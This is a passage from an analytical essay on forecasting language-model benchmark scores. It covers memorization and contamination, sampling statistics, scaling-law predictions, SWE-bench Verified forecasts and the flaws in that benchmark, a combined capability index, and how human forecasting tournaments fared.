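Fresh variants are the obvious remedy for memorization, provided they are about as hard as the original. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment in which GPT-4 added 27 and 62 much more reliably in base 10 than in base 9. This suggests that it relied on familiar sums, but base 9 is harder for people too, so not all of the drop is evidence of memorization. Replacing "strawberry" with "cranberry" is a cleaner comparison. Variants also stop being fresh once somebody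 publishes them.

Another remedy is to use questions that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2 of…* uses Project Euler, a series of math problems that require programming. The model has to solve at least three of the first five problems published after its release, with up to three attempts and three hours of computation per problem. The result is based on the first public document that reports an attempt at all five.

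In December 2025 the price was 63%. If the model has the same, independent chance of solving each problem, that price implies a 57% chance per problem. One trader noted that GPT-5 had solved about half of the most recent problems, though these didn't count because they were older than GPT-5. With a 50% chance per problem, the probability of solving at least three would be 50%.

The dates prevent contamination, but the rules don't forbid web search, so a model that can browse might find somebody's solution. The rules also define the "next major release" broadly, as the next model that meets any one of three conditions, one of which is being called "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5". GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, so qualified before GPT-5 did.

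### How much a few right answers prove

Suppose a model has a true success rate of p on some question and a tester runs it n times independently. The chance that it passes every time is p^n. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Five passes out of five show that the true pass rate is at least 55%, as mentioned for the multiplication test, and ten out of ten show that it is at least 74%. A tester needs 59 straight passes to show that the rate is at least 95%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. Likewise, if a model never does something in ten runs, the true rate at which it does it could still be as high as 26%.

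These bounds apply only to whatever the tester sampled. A hundred correct answers about "strawberry" show that the model is reliable on "strawberry" and give no information about "cranberry". If the program uses greedy decoding, even that is too generous, because the hundred runs are really one run repeated. To learn about words in general, the tester has to draw different words at random. For k questions with m runs each,

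variance of the average score = B / k + W / (k × m)

B measures how much the true success rate varies from one question to another, and W measures how much the result varies between runs of the same question. Extra runs reduce only the error from W. If a model always gets some words right and always gets the others wrong, W is zero and repeating the questions does not improve the estimate.

Rabe and colleagues' own experiment shows how misleading a one-word test can be. They trained two small models, one with ordinary embeddings and one whose embeddings included each token's spelling. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one correctly answered 3. But the modified model scored only 27.4% on 2,450 counting questions with other words and letters, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model.

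A test with too few words can be misleading even if it uses different words. If a model miscounts 15% of all words, it will make no mistakes on a test of ten randomly drawn words about 20% of the time. With twenty words, that falls to about 4%.

### Ten requests and the word "delve"

One prompt can be enough if the forecast is about that prompt. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 like to delve?* was a bet on whether GPT-5 would use the word "delve" often, as earlier models did. The question's writer would ask GPT-5 ten times for an introduction to an article about global warming and the indigenous people of Finland, and the market would resolve Yes if at least five answers contained any form of "delve". It resolved No in August 2025 because none of the ten answers did.

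The result was clear because it was so far from the threshold. A model that used "delve" in half its answers would produce ten answers without it only about once in a thousand tries. Luck would have mattered much more closer to the threshold. A model that used the word in 40% of its answers would use it in at least five of ten answers 37% of the time.

The trend depended on which models a trader looked at. The question's description listed 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and 8 out of 10 with GPT-4, which pointed to Yes. One trader tested more models and found 90% for GPT-4o but zero for the newer GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. That trader suggested that reasoning might make models less likely to delve, but GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so its zero counts against that explanation. Still, the newest models' results pointed to the right answer.

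The same trader got "delve" from GPT-3.5 in only one of ten runs, compared with all ten in the description, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The trader suspected that ChatGPT adds hidden instructions to the prompt, and the two people may also have used different versions of the model. The rules specified "default settings" but not whether these were ChatGPT's or those of OpenAI's interface for programmers. With GPT-3.5, the choice between them could have decided the bet.

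### A pelican judged by eye

The programmer Simon Willison tests language models with a prompt that has no right answer: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). SVG describes a picture in text, as shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write one. Willison started with 16 models and chose the subject partly because he doubted that any such drawings were in the training data.

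The test became famous, and people began to suspect developers of training their models for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison replied that he would catch them by trying other animals and vehicles. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tried this systematically. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and another model graded the 1,008 pictures. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After Castillo adjusted for the difficulty of each combination, no developer's model had a significant advantage on the pelican on a bicycle.

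The experiment could miss a modest amount of cheating, since its margins of error were about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The adjusted analysis also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so it would not detect cheating if all of them had trained on pelicans equally. The low overall ranking makes that less likely, though it could also be low because pelicans on bicycles are hard to draw. Castillo acknowledges that the experiment would also miss a developer that trained on SVG drawings in general.

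Evidence on how closely the pelican drawings match broader rankings is informal. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican…* (2026), Willison wrote that more useful models had generally drawn better pelicans since 2024. But that day, a 21-gigabyte model running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's latest release, though he very much doubted that it was the more useful model. The laptop model also won with a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had kept in reserve.

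In November 2026, Willison (2026) compared pelican drawings by three of Google's Gemini 4 models. He judged Carbon's the best, then Neon's, then Hydrogen's. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines results from several benchmarks into an index, scored Neon 61, Carbon 60 and Hydrogen 54. Both rankings put Hydrogen last, but they reversed the top two models, which were only a point apart on the index. At a higher reasoning setting, Hydrogen used about six times as many tokens and drew a pelican that Willison considered competitive with Neon's, so its rank depended on the setting as well as on the model.

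There is a good case for tests like this. The ordinary Hydrogen drawing cost four cents, and anybody can see what is wrong with a bicycle frame. The prompt has also stayed the same since 2024, whereas developers and researchers keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. The question about Hackergame titles is also useful because it is repeated. Ananya quotes the researcher Yanai Elazar, who takes the opposing view that a good score on a data set shows only that a model does well on that data set.

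Elazar's warning applies most strongly when a forecaster compares models released at about the same time. Over two years, nearly everything about language models improved, so almost any task they initially did badly would have seemed to track general ability. It is harder to choose between two models released on the same morning, and the pelican test failed to do this. There is slightly more reason to think letter counting has wider relevance, because Rabe and colleagues' spelling-aware embeddings also improved their models' general text prediction. The gain was equivalent to about 8% more training compute, which is small compared with the tenfold increases forecasters usually base their trends on.

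## Coding scores predicted from computing power and release dates

Large training runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers want to know in advance how well the finished model will perform. Two published forecasts tried to predict programming ability. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted part of GPT-4's score on a coding test from the compute used to train it. In February 2025, researchers used release dates to predict how many software bugs the best models would be able to fix by January 2026.

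### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. The easier one concerned the model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The models in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, and it was accurate.

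A forecast of loss doesn't tell anyone how many working programs a model will write. The second prediction therefore concerned HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model reads a description of a Python function and has to write the function. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average over problems of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

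where α and k are positive constants. An invented example shows why this extrapolates better than the pass rate itself. Let GPT-4's compute be 1 and k be 0.2, and suppose that a model with a thousandth of the compute solves a problem in 5% of its attempts.

| Compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 7.53 | 0.05% |
| 0.0001 | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.89 | 15% |
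| 0.1 | 1.19 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 47% |

Each tenfold increase in compute divides the middle column by 1.58, so a forecaster with only the first three rows can extend the pattern to predict the last. The pass rates don't follow such a regular pattern, and a straight line through those in the second and third rows would predict only 17% at full compute. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for arithmetic, published later the same year, has the same shape.

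Averaging logarithms also makes progress on hard problems visible early. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model goes from solving one of them once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100. The average pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point. The average logarithm changes by 1.15, as much as if the pass rate on that problem had gone from 10% to 100%.

The drawback is that the logarithm of zero is undefined. A model with a true pass rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts, so estimating very low rates takes a very large number of attempts or is impossible. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

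OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in a graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This is a good result for a thousandfold extrapolation, but outsiders cannot check most of it because OpenAI did not publish the other graphs or the amount of compute.

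The forecast was also narrower than a forecast of the HumanEval score, because models with the same average logarithm of the pass rate can have different average pass rates. A model that solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but its average pass rate is 50% rather than 30%. GPT-4's published score was 67.0%, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have predicted that number. A forecaster predicting when a model will reach 95% would also need to include the 15 problems that OpenAI left out.

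OpenAI gives one example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster, which is accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task is to judge whether a gamble was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen with size among earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

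*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds:

−ln(pass rate with n attempts) = E + A / C^α

The constants E, A and α all depend on n. The new term E allows for a ceiling. If E is 0.05, the pass rate levels off at 95% however much compute the developer adds. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate for the whole benchmark, so it does predict an overall score. Allowing more attempts raises α, so the gap below the ceiling shrinks faster as compute grows. A forecast for one attempt therefore can't be turned into a forecast for ten by adding a fixed amount.

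### How often such curves hold

OpenAI's successful forecast covered only its own models and selected problems. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who made the second coding forecast, summarize a broader test from 2024, in which Owen modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, as a function of compute. He could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. An average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel, but most milestones concern a single task. Ho and colleagues also cite Owen's finding that forecasts are especially hard before a score reaches the steep part of its sigmoid.

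Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted the failures. A "downstream" task is one that people want a model to do, as opposed to predicting the next token. Researchers often try to forecast these scores from the loss, with a formula such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Lourie and colleagues checked how well this kind of curve fitted 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

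Seemingly harmless choices also affected the result. Models trained on different text have to be compared on some common text, and Lourie and colleagues tried both ordinary web pages and code in 100 programming languages. Switching between them reversed which of two training collections looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Ten of the tasks had also been used in another project, and at least three showed different trends there. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices.

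The 39% shouldn't be read as the chance that any given forecast will work, partly because some of the failures may come from testing too narrow a range of models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the project whose largest models had a billion parameters, but did in the project with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that their data come from only two projects, which could share biases. Still, the count shows that forecasters can't assume a smooth curve exists before checking the particular task.

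*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a better metric removes only some of the irregularity, as with the jumps in arithmetic scores. It also describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same. This finding is more useful to a developer forecasting its own next model than to an outsider comparing several companies' models, who can't assume that the training data are the same.

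*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network, which predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic (sigmoid) curve. It also worked on families of models that weren't in its training data. But it needs the early part of a curve, so it can't forecast the accuracy of a model whose training hasn't started.

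### The best score that a given amount of compute allows

Two models trained with the same compute can score very differently, because developers continue to train them in different ways afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore forecast the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of compute, not the average. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models and six benchmarks, none of them a coding test. To avoid relying on a few freak results, they estimated the level that 98% of models stay below:

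score = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log10 C)))

The curve starts at y0 and levels off at y0 + L. The fitting penalty is 49 times as large for a point above the curve as for a point the same distance below it, which places the curve near the top of the data. For 10^24 FLOP, the fitted limit was 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

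They then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using three pairs of periods up to March 2025. If the curve still held, 98% of the newer models would fall below it. Within groups of models with similar compute, the actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. For a flat line that ignored compute, the average difference was 3.6 points, so knowing the compute improved the predictions modestly.

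A newer model that beats the curve by one point counts the same as one that beats it by 40, so the 2.2 points don't measure how far off the predicted scores were. The test covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. It shows that the limit for a given amount of compute was fairly stable from one period to the next, but predicting how a model trained with ten times more compute will score is harder.

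That stability did not hold for mathematics. In a separate fit that included release dates, the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. For that amount of compute, the limit on MATH was 54% on the curve without dates. The two fits use different sets of models, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A forecaster who used compute alone would have overestimated how large a model needed to be to reach these scores, because developers were learning to get them from smaller models.

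### From a release date to a coding score

Pimpale and colleagues started from release dates instead. Their most prominent forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests for Python software. A model has to edit the software so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a more reliable, human-checked subset of an older benchmark, intended partly for forecasting how well models can act on their own.

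Such tasks require an *agent*, a language model connected to a program, called a *scaffold*, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best models. Two used a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score.

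One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The other measure, PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

To backtest the methods, the researchers took 38 openly available models with results on six benchmarks and divided them into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. For the best models, the table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error in percentage points that gives extra weight to large misses.

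| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 performed best. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo anyway, because nearly all leading models have a public rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 is probably not meaningful with so few leading models. Some test periods were only two months long, which is a more serious weakness because the forecast had to reach almost a year ahead. The six benchmarks also tested question answering rather than agentic work.

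They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The *low-elicitation* forecast used 17 models they had tested with one simple scaffold, which offered a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The *high-elicitation* forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The data in their appendix are enough to retrace the low-elicitation forecast:

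1. Keep each model that had a higher Elo rating than every earlier one. There are seven, from GPT-3.5 at 1,106 to OpenAI's o1 at 1,335.
2. Fit a straight line to their ratings. It rises by about 77 points a year and reaches 1,400 in January 2026.
3. Fit a sigmoid to the scores of all 14 models that have both a rating and a score. The result is roughly score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.013 × (rating − 1,388))).
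4. Put 1,400 into the sigmoid, which gives 54%.

This matches the published forecast of 54%. The same curve reaches 90% in January 2028, also as published. The high-elicitation forecast was 87% for January 2026 and reached 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

A rating only measures a model relative to the others on the site. The 1,400 therefore represents a fixed lead over the models of early 2025, whatever number the site might display a year later. The highest score used to fit the sigmoid was 34%, so its upper half was extrapolated.

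### How the two forecasts turned out

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified at the start of January 2026 was 80.9%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list on the website There's AI For That made up largely of developers' own claims, dates the result to 24 November 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 80.9% as still the highest score on 23 February.

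The high-elicitation forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. In time, the miss was about three and a half months, since Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% on 16 April. Steel.dev lists an undated score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos. That score must have come after OpenAI's February announcement, so the 90% milestone also fell near or somewhat after the predicted month and well within the interval.

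The low-elicitation forecast did much worse. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports on a leaderboard where every model gets only a command line and a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, nearly 23 points above the forecast. The ranking dates from February, but the model had been available since November. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores of 77.8% to 79% for the same model with three openly available agents.

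On the fitted curve, 76.8% corresponds to a rating of about 1,480, which the trend would have reached in January 2027. Progress with simple scaffolds was about a year ahead of the forecast. The conditions weren't identical, since the leaderboard ran Opus 4.5 with a high reasoning setting and Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold stopped after 50 messages. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that models trained to reason at length might make both forecasts too low, and the forecast for the simple scaffold was much too low.

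The forecasts implied that better scaffolds would still add 33 points in January 2026. The best actual score was only about four points higher than the best with a simple scaffold. The most likely reason is that developers had begun training models to plan, use tools and check their work, so an elaborate scaffold had less to add. A forecaster who treats the benefit of elicitation as fixed will miss such a change.

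A six-point miss is also about the smallest difference that such scores can reliably show. gu-log cites Anthropic research in which changing the size of the virtual machine that ran the tests moved SWE-bench scores by six points. The forecast itself is slightly uncertain, because Pimpale and colleagues give 54% and 87% in their results but 55% and 85% in their introduction.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

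Elo ratings depend on which answers people like, and a single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near the top. Ho and colleagues instead combine many benchmarks into one scale, using the capability C and difficulty D introduced earlier. Each benchmark also has its own slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A steep slope means that scores rise from low to high over a small range of capability, because the problems are about equally hard.

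Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder test have a slope of 1. An older model scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 2. A newer model scores 73% on the harder test, so its capability is 3. Nobody has given the newer model the easy test, but the formula can predict that it would score 95%, because the older model's scores put both tests on the same scale.

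The links are numerous and don't agree exactly, so a program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit 1,324 scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which provide few links. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if every capability and difficulty doubles while the slopes halve. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 0 and its slope to 1.

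The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to newer data, on a scale with larger numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. They are the only models listed without margins of error, so they evidently anchor the scale. As of 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when released. Models without special training in reasoning gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If the faster trend continues, a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 would score 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

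The change of slope helps explain why the low-elicitation forecast was too low. Extended to January 2026, the slower line gives about 141 and the faster one gives 156, a difference of 15 points, or about a year of progress at the new rate. Pimpale and colleagues had two reasoning models in their data, o1 and o1-mini, but most of their models predated the change. Too few reasoning models were available in February 2025 for anyone to estimate the new slope reliably.

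A model's position on the common scale predicts its average performance across many benchmarks, but can be a poor predictor of its score on a single benchmark. The table lists ECI scores alongside developer-reported results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Released | ECI | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 80.8% |
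| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 146.8 | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 87.6% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ECI rose by five points, or about four months' progress, while the coding score stayed the same. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, ECI rose by one point and the coding score by almost seven. MiniMax M2.5 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified despite an ECI eight points lower. Different scaffolds may account for some of this, but a forecaster who knew each model's future ECI exactly would still have been badly wrong about when the coding score would change.

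Specialization is another reason. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Companies apparently put their effort into different skills. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the common scale still accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, so it is a reasonable starting point, but the forecaster then has to adjust for the company most likely to reach the milestone first.

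### Flawed tests and leaked answers

The benchmark itself may also have kept scores flat around 80%. In its February announcement, OpenAI noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It had examined the 138 problems that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the benchmark. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests rejected solutions that worked.

That comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other problems, but it is surely well below 59.4%, because models regularly solve most of them. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. They had assumed a ceiling of 100%, a natural assumption for a benchmark that people had checked.

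Yet later models did score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. A model can sometimes pass a flawed problem by guessing what the test's writer expected, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. It can also pass because it saw the original correction in its training data. The problems come from public software, so the corrections are public too, and OpenAI described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". The scores alone don't show how much each explanation contributed.

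OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be unhappy with SWE-bench Verified, since a competitor held the record. But OpenAI had also created the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* independently labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems. It also made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month don't form a single trend.

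The 82 flawed problems don't change the outcome of a bet on the published score, because 80.9% is still less than 87%. But they matter a lot for forecasting skill at fixing software. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 404 problems, which means it solved 97% of the 418 sound problems if it passed none of the flawed ones, and only 77% if it passed all of them. The forecast of 87% is in the middle of that range, so it could have been too high or too low as a prediction of skill.

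The forecast must be converted before it can apply to SWE-bench Pro, because the same percentage would mean something different there. This can be done on the common scale, using models tested on both benchmarks to estimate SWE-bench Pro's difficulty and slope. But if some of the old scores came from leaked answers, the conversion would carry that error into the new forecast.

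## Exam and competition scores: what human forecasters expected

People often forecast test scores by judgement, without fitting a curve. They look at past scores, think about what developers might try next and state a probability. Since 2021 several groups have done this for well-known exams and competitions. Until about 2023 most of them expected much slower progress than actually occurred. A large survey at the end of 2024 was more accurate, though it missed one result by 20 points.

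### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. He describes it in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Participants predicted what the best published scores on four tests would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were for language models: MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

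The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Forecasters slightly underestimated progress on video recognition, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

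The MATH forecast was reasonable given the trend forecasters could see. Hendrycks and colleagues, who released MATH in 2021, had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected accuracy to reach 52% as early as 2025.

The better methods arrived within about a year. Google's Minerva was a 540-billion-parameter model further trained on mathematical and technical text. Its prompt included worked examples, and it solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts added almost 17 points by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size wouldn't be enough, but a forecaster who extended the trend in size was assuming that nobody would find the missing methods soon.

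The size of the miss was also partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day the 2022 forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the forecasts had resolved a day earlier. But the same forecasters expected only 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, so they underestimated the pace of progress by years regardless of the closing date.

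Low pay and a poor interface explain little of this. The prizes came to about $20 per participant per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on width. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

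### A second round with the reasoning written down

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning behind them. He used three methods for MATH.

1. He extended the trend. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85.1%. On other tests, a large early jump had usually given way to slower gains, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed. That gave 71%.
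2. He listed improvements that somebody could make. A better way of choosing among a model's answers might add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. More mathematical training might add 5. Altogether he expected 21 points if a large developer tried, which also gave 71%.
3. He estimated the chance that nobody would try. Six record-setting language models had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For major papers on mathematics, at 1.1 a year, it is 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he raised it to 12%, partly because a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other.

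He settled on a median of 71%, then moved it to 73% after seeing that forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 74%.

For MMLU he noticed that two existing models were good at different subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics exams, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those exams make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model as good as the better of the two in every subject would score

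67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Hypermind's median for a year later was 72.5%, less than the two existing models could have scored between them.

| Forecast | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | 12.7% | 57.1% |
| Result, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

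Steinhardt did well on both tests, though he judged that Metaculus did slightly better. He was also partly right about where the gains would come from. A version of GPT-4 set the MATH record after OpenAI trained it on correct worked solutions written by the model itself. Steinhardt guesses that this training added 8 points, and that GPT-4's larger size and better training added about 11. He had overlooked that larger models usually learn from more text, and that a new model can be worse in some respects. This version of GPT-4, for example, had far less specialized mathematical training than Minerva.

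The accuracy of Steinhardt's MATH forecast depended on an eligibility rule. The same OpenAI paper described a better method of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but the method used training data that the rules excluded. With those points, the result would have been around 80%, and the forecast would have been too low. In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code. Commenters disagreed about whether that should count, because contestants in many mathematics competitions can't even use a calculator.

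Forecasts of published scores also depend on when companies publish. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters without this knowledge were in effect predicting an announcement about a model that already existed.

### Specialists and superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, a mix of specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven forecasting record. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't taken Minerva's result into account.

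The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The last row concerns the school competition discussed below.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
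| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four, but across the 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI don't seem to come from a general doubt about technology, since they overestimated carbon capture. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

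Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The result is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolating trends in AI test scores, which can jump by 40 points.

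### The Olympiad wager

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI. They disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before the contest. Christiano put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

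They bet no money. The winner would get credit for having been the better forecaster, which Christiano measured in bits:

- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8) = 1 bit;
- if none did, Christiano would gain log2(92/84) = 0.13 bits.

The payoffs are unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. One gave it a 16% chance, twice the other's 8%, but their probabilities of no gold medal, 84% and 92%, were nearly the same.

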